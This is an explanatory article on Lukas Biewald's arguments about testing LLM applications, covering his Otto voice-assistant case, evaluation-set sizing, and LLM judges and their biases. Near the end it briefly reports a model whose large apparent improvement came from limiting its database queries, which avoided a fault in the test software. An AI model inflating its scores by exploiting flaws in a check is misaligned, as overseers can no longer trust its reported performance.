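# Lukas Biewald on testing LLM applications and making them reliable

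## Why Biewald says LLM applications are hard to make reliable

Lukas Biewald has spent most of his career selling tools and data to people who build machine-learning systems. According to AI Engineer's *Lukas Biewald*, a profile from the organisers of a conference where he spoke, he studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford, worked on search at Yahoo, and co-founded CrowdFlower with Chris Van Pelt in 2007. CrowdFlower combined software with human judgment to label the examples that models learn from. It later became Figure Eight, and Appen bought it in 2019. Biewald, Van Pelt and Shawn Lewis had started Weights & Biases (W&B) in 2017, beginning with software that records every experiment a model developer runs. Biewald also interviews researchers and founders on his podcast, *Gradient Dissent*. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, completed its purchase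 of W&B in May 2025. Biewald is now CoreWeave's senior vice president for AI initiatives, according to theCUBE's (2026) listing for Fully Connected, a conference that W&B has held since 2023 and now runs with CoreWeave.

Biewald sells tools for the problem he describes. That is a reason to check which obstacles he stresses and which he leaves out, though it doesn't make him wrong.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text, one small piece (a "token") at a time. An LLM application is software that sends inputs to such a model and uses the outputs to do a job for a user, such as answering an airline customer's questions about refunds. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out several steps, usually with tools such as a booking database. A trace is the record of one run, including its inputs, model calls, tool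 calls, retrieved documents, outputs, time and cost. In an evaluation, developers run the application on chosen questions and score the answers. The fixed collection of questions they use, often with expected answers, is an evaluation set. A regression is a question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Nondeterminism means that the same question can get different answers on different runs.

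### The argument of the 2024 talk

Biewald (2024) makes the argument most fully in *Productionizing GenAI Models*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. He told developers that AI is "so easy to demo and so hard to productionize", meaning hard to turn into something customers can rely on. He acknowledged that ordinary software has the same trait, to a lesser degree. He said his own staff and startups looking for investment showed him astonishing demos all the time. A product has to handle whatever people type into it, not just the few inputs a presenter picks for a demo. Executives see the demo and assume that the product is nearly finished. "There's something about AI that makes CEOs stupid," Biewald said. He said they stop listening to customers and release "absolutely terrible" things.

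He then asked why AI developers need new tools, given that every software company was launching an AI version of its existing ones. He answered that the work is different. Ordinary software development is "a linear process", in which programmers add code and the product generally gets better. Developers of an LLM application try a new prompt or model and see what happens, and each change tends to help some cases and harm others. Biewald therefore concluded that they will never have a meaningful CI/CD test that passes 100%. CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) is the practice of running automatic tests every time a programmer changes the code, usually blocking the change if any test fails.

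A software company protects its code, but in AI work, Biewald argued, "it's the learning that's your IP" (intellectual property), and the final prompt or model is only an outcome of that learning. The valuable part is knowing which prompts and workflows failed. If nobody saves that knowledge, the company loses it when the employee who gained it leaves. Even well-intentioned people forget to write things down, so software should record everything in the background. A colleague can then pick up where the first developer stopped, and the team gets through experiments faster, which Biewald sees as the way to get a product from demo to release. He said that most of the experiments on his own home voice assistant failed, and that a colleague who had only heard the talk would probably repeat them.

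This also describes W&B's original product. The premise is hard to dispute, since people do forget things and change jobs. But saving a prompt and its settings doesn't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the result, especially when the model runs on another company's servers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of how token probabilities vary between runs, cites a method for detecting that a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. A team therefore needs to save the outputs as well as the prompt and settings.

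Biewald bases this mostly on what he has seen among W&B's customers. He said the company had thousands of them, including nearly all the companies that build the large models. This gives him a wide view of the industry, but companies that pay for experiment tracking may well be the ones that find experiments hard to manage.

### Two shows of hands

Biewald also asked the audience at the start how many had LLM applications in production at their company. He estimated more than 70%, probably the highest share he had ever seen. When he asked why, in that case, they had come, somebody answered, "It's not going great." Near the end he asked how many felt they were doing solid evaluations, and he said it was "a lot less", without giving a figure.

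The poll can't show that most companies release LLM applications without testing them properly, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the difficulty of getting AI into production, Biewald estimated the number of raised hands by eye, and nobody defined "solid".

The 70% is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only about 30% raised their hands for custom-built applications. Far fewer did for purchased ones, until an audience member pointed out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, might count, and Biewald reckoned that had to include most of the room. A company that only buys Copilot has much less of its own to evaluate, so the second show of hands is better compared with the 30%. Without a number for that second show, the size of the gap is unknown. Every builder in the room could even have been satisfied with their tests, though Biewald, who could see the hands, thought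 people were "not feeling great" about the subject.

In *Fully Connected 2026* (2026), a page promoting recordings of the conference, CoreWeave warns that "too many projects stall" between pilot and production but doesn't say how many.

### Would repeatable outputs solve the problem?

Biewald's argument relies heavily on nondeterminism, and research since his talk has made that part easier to test. Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. A temperature of zero and a fixed random seed still don't always produce identical outputs, as *Beyond Reproducibility* notes, although many people assume they do.

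The remaining variation comes from the servers. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls the usual explanation, rounding combined with parallel hardware, incomplete. It draws on 2025 work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that the individual calculations can be repeatable for a given batch of requests. But a server processes many users' requests together, and the make-up of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice.

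Engineers can make outputs repeatable, but doing so reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by making the calculations independent of the batch, and that this reduced throughput by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a system that generates text in the normal way, verifies it, and rolls back where the check fails, so the overhead grows with the share of requests that need repeatable answers. The paper adds that many uses of LLMs neither need exact repeatability nor benefit from it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether. It distinguishes bitwise stability (the same characters every time) from distributional stability (the same spread of answers) and semantic stability (the same meaning), which is the kind an airline passenger cares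 about.

How much of Biewald's problem would full repeatability solve for the airline? Suppose that without it, the program gets each of the 100 questions in its evaluation set right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 pass on a given run is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A rule that blocks any release with a failed test would block this program almost two times in three, even if nothing had changed between runs. With 500 questions, all of them would pass less than 1% of the time.

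If the outputs were repeatable and the average stayed the same, the program would always get the same 99 questions right and the same one wrong, so it would fail the test on every run. The developers would be better off, because they could find the bad case and attribute a regression to their latest change rather than to chance, but the program would be no more accurate.

A repeatable model can still be sensitive to small changes in the input. It can answer "Can I get my money back?" correctly every time and get "Could I have my money back, please?" wrong every time. Passengers will phrase the question in more ways than any evaluation set can include, and one edit to the prompt can change the answers to all of them. This sensitivity seems to be the larger part of the difficulty, and Biewald tends not to distinguish it from nondeterminism. His remark about tests that never fully pass makes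 most sense as a claim about broad tests. Developers can get 100% on a short list of cases that must never fail, and he said in the same talk that his customers keep such lists. But if a program passes everything in a broad evaluation set, its developers can no longer use that set to find what to fix.

### Is ordinary software so linear?

Biewald makes ordinary software development sound smoother than it is, though he did say only that things "generally" improve. Programmers run regression tests because changes to ordinary code break things that used to work, and plenty of new features make a product worse. Google's *ML project planning*, a guide for developers, draws a similar contrast between traditional projects "with clear paths" and machine-learning projects, where teams often have to try several approaches before one works. But the guide is about estimating the time and effort a machine-learning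 project will take, which isn't quite the same as rewriting a prompt. The actual difference is narrower than "linear versus experimental". A programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code and fix them without disturbing unrelated features, whereas a change to a prompt affects every input at once, and nobody can tell what the effects will be just by reading it.

One practitioner's experience supports Biewald on this point but complicates his remedy. *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (The CTO Advisor, 2026) describes its writer's experiments with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own examples. The hard part was the cycle of preparing data, training, evaluating and diagnosing, more than the computing power for any single run. In some of these experiments, the evaluation scores went up while the model got worse. This is a single account without figures,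 and the article discloses that Tech Field Day, which ran the event where the writer saw CoreWeave present, subsidised the trip. Still, it describes a failure that more evaluation of the same kind would not have caught, because the scores were measuring the wrong thing.

Evaluation does little about some obstacles. InfoQ's *Why Most Machine Learning Projects Fail to Reach Production* lists five reasons for failure: choosing the wrong problem, poor data or labels, the gap between a model and a finished product, a mismatch between offline and online results, and non-technical blockers. Good testing should help with the offline-online mismatch and expose some of the bad data, but a high score is little evidence that the company picked a problem worth solving. Biewald advises teams to get a rough prototype to users early, which might reveal a poor choice, but his talk treats evaluation as the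 foundation.

### What he said before and after

Biewald made the core of this argument before the current generation of LLM applications. In *Why are Machine Learning Projects so Hard to Manage?* (2020), first published by early 2019, he wrote that teams struggle to set goals because they can't tell in advance what will be hard. For example, computers had beaten the world chess champion more than twenty years earlier, but reliably picking up the pieces was still difficult. Notes from a guest lecture, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Lukas Biewald (Weights & Biases)* (2019), list "unpredictable and opaque" among the properties of machine learning. By 2024 he was making the same argument about a much larger group of developers.

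In 2025, soon after the sale to CoreWeave, Biewald again described LLMs as nondeterministic and hard to test, this time on Seth Levine's podcast, Learning from Machine Learning. In 2024 he had said that the tests would never all pass. Now he said that developers would never have "a hundred percent test coverage". He still tied this to nondeterminism, but the claim about coverage is stronger because it applies even to a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

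Biewald said W&B's early customers trained their own models and assumed they should evaluate them, so they asked only how to do it. Many of the newcomers are software developers with less background in statistics, who find evaluations annoying to set up and don't see their value at first. W&B now has to "convince people to do evaluations", he told Levine's podcast. That fits the second show of hands, though Biewald's own company is trying to convince them. He was fairly generous to vibes testing, which means trying an application by hand and judging it by impression. He said machine-learning researchers had tended to make the opposite mistake of studying averages and reading too few individual outputs.

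One of Biewald's remarks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. He called AI "so underhyped" and told businesses disappointed that it hadn't yet solved all their problems to relax and "wait a month", because it soon would. He was half joking, but if a better model is about to arrive, a company might do better to wait for it than to spend weeks on prompt experiments. What the team learned about the old model's failings would also lose much of its value after the switch, which weakens the claim that this learning is the lasting asset. The evaluation set would keep more of its value, because the airline's passengers will still ask about refunds and the company will need to check whether the new model is better.

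## His worked example: a home voice assistant taken from 0% to 98% accuracy

Most of the advice in the 2024 talk rests on one project, a home voice assistant called Otto. Biewald built it during a few weeks off work after the birth of his second child. His older daughter had asked Alexa to play her favourite song, and Alexa couldn't identify it, although she asked for "Baby Shark" about five times a day. She asked if her father could build an Alexa. A neighbour had just shown him a small language model running on a $200 device, so he thought he might be able to. He said many of W&B's business customers were doing something very similar.

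### From speech to a function call

Otto first passes the sound to Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model, which turns it into text. A small language model then turns the text into a function call, a line of code that names a routine and supplies the details it needs. Finally a short program, which Biewald calls a skill, carries out the call. The slides for a version of the talk, Biewald, in *OttoBot*, give the exact line that "What's the weather in Boston?" should produce:

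`weather(location="Boston")`

The weather skill takes the word "Boston" and gets the forecast from an online weather service. Biewald said this skill was about five lines long and that Copilot could write it instantly. Other skills set timers, fetch news or tell stories, and a function called `other()` covers anything that isn't a command.

The hard part is getting the line exactly right. If the model writes `Sure! weather(location="Boston")`, a person can see that it has picked the right function, but Python stops with a syntax error and the assistant gives no forecast. Other outputs run but are still wrong. The project's public log, in *Capecape's workspace*, belongs to Thomas Capelle, an engineer at W&B, and includes a request for a story about a superhero and a villain. The model produced `story()`, with no subject, instead of `story(description="superhero and villain")`. In another case,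 it turned a bit of conversation containing the word "time" into `timecheck()`, so Otto would have told the time to people who hadn't asked for it.

The need for a fast response limited Biewald's choice of model. He said that a wait of more than a couple of hundred milliseconds was "incredibly painful", though he gave no measurements. To produce each token, a computer has to read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a model ten times the size takes roughly ten times as long on the same cheap hardware. A large model would therefore be too slow on a cheap device at home, though it could still run in a data centre. Biewald said that plenty of companies would host a model for him, but he wanted to do it himself.

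### Changing the prompt and the model

He started with Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and made the changes below. The drop to 51% appears in the slides, but he didn't mention it in the talk.

| Model and change | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, default prompt | 0% |
| Llama 2, prompt listing the functions | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, similar prompt | 11% |
| Llama 2 Chat, prompt changed after reading the errors | 75% |
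| Llama 2 Chat, examples added to the prompt | 51% |
| Mistral 7B, prompt with examples | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 98% |

The initial 0% may be a poor measure of Llama 2's ability. One run of the plain model in the log also scored 0%, but its stock prompt never mentioned the functions, so no model could have guessed what Biewald had named them. His first attempt at prompt engineering, which means rewriting the instructions sent to the model with each request, listed the functions and asked for only a function call in reply. The output now contained the right answer, but with invented text around it, so Otto still couldn't run it. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on conversations, followed the instructions a little better.

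Biewald attributes the jump from 11% to 75% to looking at the errors and "incorporating feedback". The only change visible on the slides is a label at the end of the prompt, "FUNCTION_CALL:", misspelt as "FUCTION_CALL:". The label still worked because the most likely text to follow it is a function call on its own.

The log contains a cleaner test of the same trick. All the scores in its 20 most recent evaluation runs are multiples of 1/62, so the test set almost certainly had 62 cases. With the label in the prompt, Capecape recorded 49 correct answers out of 62 for Mistral. Five minutes later, with only the label removed, the score was zero, although 42 answers passed a looser check that the log doesn't define. Much of the early improvement therefore seems to have come from better formatting. If the looser check only ignored stray text around the call, a few lines of ordinary code could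 have achieved much of the same improvement.

Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, came out while Biewald was working on Otto. Weights & Biases' *Fine-tuning Mistral 7B with W&B*, an article from October 2023, described it as comparable to models with 13 billion parameters (weights), nearly twice its size. Biewald swapped it in and reported 79% accuracy, and he told the audience that teams who are ready to switch models can get "free accuracy improvements". He misspoke a moment later when he called "77 percent" still really annoying. The slides show 79%, and Weights & Biases' *MistralAI-Instruct Fine-tune*, a report on the test results, gives 0.7903.

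Whether the improvement was free is less clear. On the night of the 79% result, the log also has Llama 2 Chat, without any fine-tuning, at 82%. The two models responded to examples in the prompt in opposite ways:

| Model, not fine-tuned | No examples in prompt | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 51 of 62 (82%) | 32 of 62 (52%) |
| Mistral 7B | 28 of 62 (45%) | 49 of 62 (79%) |

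The wording of the prompts also varied slightly between runs, so examples may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who tested both models only without examples would have rejected Mistral, while one who tested them only with examples would have thought it far better. Llama's best result was two cases better than Mistral's. Switching models took Biewald almost no programming, but comparing them fairly takes time because each model needs its own search for a good prompt.

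### Fine-tuning on examples from ChatGPT

At 79% accuracy, Otto still annoyed Biewald, so he turned to fine-tuning. A 7B model has about seven billion weights, and adjusting all of them takes far more memory than a home graphics card has. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can correct it with the product of two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together have about 65,500 entries, or 0.4% as many. QLoRA also compresses the original weights from the usual 16 bits each to 4, so seven billion of them take up 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14. Biewald ran QLoRA in a few hours on a graphics card in his basement.

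He still needed training examples, each pairing a request with the right call. He wrote a few by hand, had ChatGPT generate more in a fixed format, and fed some of those back to get more varied ones. He estimated that about 95% were good, and he went through them by hand and filtered some out. He said this gave him "a couple thousand" examples in 15 minutes. If that included the checking, he spent less than half a second on each example and could only have skimmed them, which isn't enough to find the hundred or so bad ones among 2,000. The method does avoid the problem of delay, because a large, slow model can generate the training data in advance and the small one only has to imitate it.

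Fine-tuned Mistral scored 98%, and Biewald said it started to feel like something he could ship. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, 75% accuracy means five failures a day, 79% means about four, and 98% means one every two and a half days. The assistant also turned out to work in other languages, and he tested it in Japanese. According to the conference's write-up of his talk, Otto's default version of Whisper handles only English, so anyone copying the project has to change it.

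Fine-tuning didn't help every model equally. *FineTune Evaluation of LLM on test dataset*, a Weights & Biases report on the same project, says that more data might make the fine-tuned version of plain Llama 2 "as good as the chat models", which suggests that it wasn't yet.

### What the talk leaves out

Biewald didn't tell the audience how many test cases he used, how he scored them, whether he kept them separate from the training data, or whether Whisper's mistakes counted. Most of these details are in the records.

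The 98% is 61 right out of 62 cases, a small sample for a claim about daily life. An assistant that got 95% of commands right would score at least 61 about 18% of the time, and it would fail once a day. The log shows six of the cases in full, and four of them are scraps of talk, such as "Cheers.", for which the right answer is `other()`. Ignoring chatter is useful in a device that listens to a family, but the 98% covers the whole set, so it doesn't measure accuracy on commands alone.

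The scoring rule appears to be an exact match, since the W&B reports compare outputs under the heading "answer == generation", which in Python tests whether two pieces of text are identical. A call for a story about "a superhero and a villain" would count as wrong if the expected text was "superhero and villain", though the child would get her story. The reported figures may be too low for this reason.

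The project split its data and ran its evaluations on a test portion, which prevents the crudest error, testing a model on the examples it learned from. The split would offer weaker protection if ChatGPT wrote cases on both sides of it, because generated requests tend to resemble one another. The developers also used the same 62 cases repeatedly. When somebody tries many prompts on one test set and keeps the best, part of that prompt's lead over the others is luck.

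The test inputs are text, so the 98% doesn't account for Whisper's mistakes. If Whisper misheard "Boston" as "Austin", a correct call for the weather in Austin would still be useless. If Whisper got 95% of commands right, the whole assistant would work about 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.98), and the household would be back to more than one failure a day. Salesforce's *BFCL audio benchmark*, which tests function calls made from speech, gives the example of a misheard account number. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, suggests checking transcription separately before testing the full conversation.

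The log also gives reason to doubt the 98%. Two runs reached it on the morning of 1 November 2023. Soon after midday, two runs listing the same fine-tuned model scored 85%, and three more in February and April 2024, still before the talk, scored 87%, or between two and three failures a day. The log doesn't explain the difference. It may be due to a labelling error, because three other entries list both the fine-tuned Mistral and an untuned Llama 2 Chat, and one of those has exactly the same score as Llama got with the same prompt the night before. The prompt field is blank for both 98% runs, which makes the difference harder to explain.

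### His lessons, and how far they carry

Biewald's first lesson was that the methods complement each other. Prompt engineering works very well "when you start with a terrible prompt", he said, and fine-tuning provides the final improvement. His experience with Otto supports this, although, judging from the log, most of the improvement he credited to changing the model seems to have come from the prompts.

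The records also support his remark that most of the experiments failed. The W&B reports list 129 runs. Among the 20 latest evaluations, three have no score and only two reached 98%. A colleague could learn things from the log that aren't in the talk, such as that examples made Llama 2 Chat perform worse and that removing one label reduced Mistral's accuracy to zero. This is good evidence for keeping records automatically, although blank fields don't help.

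These figures date from 2023. Small open models are now often trained to call functions, and the software that runs them supports it. Modular's *Function calling* documents one such program, which has the feature on by default but gives valid output only with models trained for it. Platypush's *Local voice assistant* (2026) describes an assistant that can run entirely on home hardware. *Running EchoKit With Fully Local AI (with Claude)* describes how its writer got a home speaker working with Whisper and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, after about four hours with an AI coding tool. Someone starting Otto today would probably avoid most of the trouble with output format, but would still have to find out how often the model picks the right function for what their own family says.

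Otto was also unusually easy to score. Each request had one expected line of code, and a computer could compare 62 of them instantly and for free. Most LLM applications write prose, and two good answers to the same question may be worded very differently. The second half of Biewald's slides covers one of these applications, WandBot, which answers questions about W&B's software. His team grouped thousands of users' questions by topic and picked one from each group, for a total of 132. Experts had to judge whether each answer was correct and whether its links were real, and they put accuracy at 70%. The team also used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, because it was cheaper and faster, but Biewald warns in the slides that its scores may not match human judgment and calls manual checking "still essential". User ratings were little help because about 70% of answers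 got none.

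## How to test a new version before release

In the 2024 talk, Biewald illustrated his case for evaluation with a story about a guest on his podcast, the unnamed chief executive of a well-known company. When Biewald asked how the company tested its LLM applications, the guest replied, "I test these applications by vibes." Biewald checked again a year later, and the executive was doing "quite a lot of evaluation".

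Although Biewald was partly making fun of the guest, he thinks that vibes testing catches the worst failures and that chief executives would have prevented some embarrassing releases by doing more of it. But a developer can't tell from an impression whether a second version has raised accuracy from 75% to 79%. If a chief executive asks each version 20 questions, the 75% version will tie with or beat the 79% version about 45% of the time. According to Biewald, the guest changed their mind about evaluation after wanting to release a second model and not knowing how to judge it.

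### From a rough prototype to nightly tests

Biewald said that customers who get LLM applications into production do four things. He listed evaluation first, but a team would probably start with a light prototype that does the whole job, however roughly. He often sees large companies perfect the first step of the job, then the second, and never give users anything to try. The airline's prototype might take a question, look up the policy and write a reply, with call-centre staff as its first users. The team then collects their feedback, builds evaluation sets, and keeps changing and retesting the application.

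The feedback can supply the test cases. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

Biewald's customers usually end up with several evaluation sets. One contains simple cases that the application must never get wrong. Another runs in 20 or 30 seconds, so a developer can quickly try out an idea. A much larger set runs every night. Anthropic similarly distinguishes regression tests, which an agent should pass nearly every time, from capability tests, which should be hard enough that it fails many of them at first. Once the agent can do a capability task reliably, the team can move that task to the regression tests.

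The time limit restricts the size of the quick set. If each answer takes three seconds and the developer can run ten at a time, 100 questions take 30 seconds. Cost matters more for the large set. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Andrew Ng gives the example of a developer who tries 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 test questions each. At one cent a question, that costs $200 a day. Ng says development costs on many of his projects had been fairly negligible until evaluations began.

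Biewald also takes it as a sign that a team lacks a good evaluation system when they ask him whether to use fine-tuning or RAG. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so that the airline's program can read the current refund policy before it answers. Biewald thinks a team with a good evaluation system could soon find out for itself which to use. His judgment is a little unfair to a team that hasn't started, because an evaluation can only compare versions that somebody has built. Reading the program's wrong answers may settle the question sooner. Better retrieval should help if the program never received the right policy page, while fine-tuning might help if it had the page but replied in the wrong format.

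### How many questions are enough?

Biewald didn't say how large an evaluation set has to be to distinguish 75% from 79%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.79 × 0.21) / (0.79 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,730

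The two numbers in the first bracket come from the chosen significance and power. The second bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

A test needs fewer questions if both versions get the same ones, because neither can get an easier sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. If the correlation between the two versions' results is 0.5, about 870 shared questions are enough. A test with 100 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

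With shared questions, the overall scores leave out something important. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better, so the test uses only those where the result changed. If the versions are equally good, each change is like a coin toss, as likely to be a fix as a break. The difference between fixes and breaks, divided by the square root of their total, gives a score called z, and a z above 1.96 meets the 5% standard. Both of these results on 500 questions could take accuracy from 75% to 79%:

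| Fixed | Broken | Net gain | z | Chance of a gap this large if the versions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 2.6 | about 1 in 100 |
| 85 | 65 | 20 | 1.6 | about 1 in 10 |

The first result is convincing and the second isn't. A team that records only the two percentages can't tell them apart.

Some fixes and breaks come from nondeterminism rather than from the new version. A developer can measure this effect by running the old version twice and counting how many results change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that variation between runs typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs of each question can reveal much smaller differences between versions.

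By this standard, Biewald's evaluation was too small to justify the voice assistant's switch from Llama 2 to Mistral. Its test set had about 62 cases, so a gain of four percentage points was only two or three of them. Even if Mistral had fixed three cases and broken none, three changes would all favor the same model a quarter of the time if the two models were equally good. A team doesn't always need this much proof, though. When two models cost the same and a mistake does little harm, it is sensible to choose the one with the higher score.

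A perfect score on the must-never-fail set is also weaker evidence than it looks. A program that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 cases (0.97^100). At 1,000 refund questions a day, that failure rate means about 30 wrong answers a day. With only ten cases, each run once, a program that fails about 26% of the time has the same 5% chance of a perfect score. If the airline must never refund more than a fixed amount, it should put the limit in the ordinary code that makes the payment.

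### Which metrics to trust

Biewald wants metrics to track what users experience or the value they get, but admits that this is very hard and depends on the application. When he started W&B, he expected customers to track 10 or 20 metrics per model. Some now have thousands or tens of thousands, and ask for better search tools to find the one they want. He attributed the number to the many ways an application can fail. His examples were self-driving car companies and banks with critical systems, so an airline's chatbot may need far fewer.

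Tracking many metrics produces false alarms. If a team investigates every change that would occur by chance 5% of the time, 1,000 metrics will produce about 50 alarms on average when nothing has changed. Even 20 independent metrics will produce at least one about 64% of the time. The team can require stronger evidence for a change in each metric, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. For 1,000 metrics, this roughly triples the number of test questions needed. It is usually easier to choose a few metrics for the release decision in advance and use the rest to investigate problems.

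In *Is the cheap model good enough?*, Bennett (2026) set criteria before testing whether a cheaper model could replace Claude Opus 5.5 in a coding agent. Bennett wanted a lower cost per solved problem, at least as many correct solutions and no noticeable loss of speed. The target was 15 seconds per task, so that developers wouldn't leave while they waited.

A team can also measure something accurately but misjudge how much it matters to users. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming agent, because long waits made the program look frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its tests had shown that less reasoning gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays on most tasks, which seemed a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

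### Scoring free text

Biewald says little in the talk about how to score answers written in ordinary prose, where a test for identical text won't work. Code can still check some things, such as whether a link works or whether a refund appears in the database after the program reports making one. These checks are cheap and give the same result every time. People are better at judging whether an explanation is clear and correct, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. An LLM judge can score thousands of answers overnight, but someone first has to measure how often it is right.

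Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 verdicts. One of their three benchmarks was MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of answers that human experts had already compared. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Raw agreement can be misleading, however. If 90% of the airline's answers are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with an expert 90% of the time and never find a bad answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

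κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that passes everything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench.

Chance can't explain all of the drop from raw agreement to kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it. With three equally common verdicts (first answer better, second better, or a tie), chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure excludes pairs the experts called ties. If kappa includes those pairs, the judges' trouble with ties probably explains much of the remaining gap.

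A judge that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked fifth on MT-Bench, came twentieth. A judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would do so half the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that this position bias has almost disappeared from 2026 judges, but that all five it tested were biased by the length of an answer. Norman and colleagues, using a different method, had found almost no length bias. A team therefore needs to test its own judge on its own answers.

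In *AI Evals*, a guide for developers, evaluation teachers Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend starting with error analysis. Someone who knows the users reads at least 30 traces without AI suggestions and writes down what went wrong, then continues to about 100 while an AI tool suggests similar cases. The team groups the notes by type of failure and counts each type. It fixes the easy failures and builds automatic checks for important ones that persist. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing evaluations before building a feature, because developers can't predict what will break.

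For each failure that needs an LLM judge, they recommend 100 to 200 examples that an expert has labelled pass or fail. The developers put some in the judge's prompt, use others to improve the judge, and keep the rest hidden until a final test. They then measure how many bad answers the judge catches and how many good ones it passes. Suppose it catches 80% of the bad answers and passes 95% of the good ones, and 50 of 1,000 answers are bad. It will flag 40 bad answers and about 48 good ones, so more than half the flagged answers will be good, and the measured failure rate will be nearly 9% when the true rate is 5%. A team that knows both error rates can correct the measured failure rate, but it still has to read the flagged answers to find out which are bad.

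Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail labels to ratings from 1 to 5. They say raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose the middle to avoid deciding, and that detecting a change in ratings takes a larger sample. The claim about sample size isn't always true, because a consistent rater conveys more information with five grades than with two. Their argument is stronger when raters are inconsistent.

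Husain and Shankar's approach also makes thousands of judge-scored metrics seem impractical. At 100 labels each, 1,000 judges would need 100,000 labels, so a company with that many metrics must be calculating nearly all of them with code. Husain and Shankar also warn against ready-made scores for qualities such as "helpfulness", but accept using them to find traces worth reading.

Reading outputs also helps when a score goes up. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article from another seller of evaluation tools, describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large improvement from a new model. The transcripts showed that the model tended to limit its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. After the engineer fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared.

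Users notice the style and tone of an answer as well as its accuracy. In December 2024, Biewald interviewed Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for *Gradient Dissent*. They discussed "vibes-based evaluation", which covers all three, and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. Gonzalez had also worked on *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which argues that evaluations concentrate on "the singular vibe of correctness". Its system finds differences between two models' outputs in traits such as tone or formatting, and uses a panel of LLM judges to measure them. It keeps traits that are clearly defined, distinguish the models and match what users prefer.

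This is almost the opposite of the chief executive's method, although both are called "vibes". An airline can compare two versions by measuring how often each one's replies sound curt, which one person's impression doesn't allow. It should keep that score separate from accuracy, since passengers may prefer a friendly answer even when it misstates the refund rule.

### How much formal evaluation does a team need?

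The founder of AgentOps, which raised money to sell evaluation tools, argues in *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't* that most AI teams need "logging, QA, and taste" instead. (QA, or quality assurance, means having people check the product.) The founder says an outside company can't supply the expertise to judge quality because quality depends on the product. Even experienced video editors disagreed about what made an AI-edited video good. The founder adds that customers complain when something fails, and that companies that buy evaluation tools often end up using only the logging.

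The article's own examples weaken its case. AgentOps ran an evaluation when it gave simulated and real shoppers the same survey and used a statistical test to compare their answers, to see whether the simulated shoppers could stand in for real ones. A friend at a voice company said the company bought no evaluation tools because evaluation was too central to its product to outsource. These are reasons not to buy evaluation products, including W&B's, but they do little to weaken Biewald's advice to evaluate.

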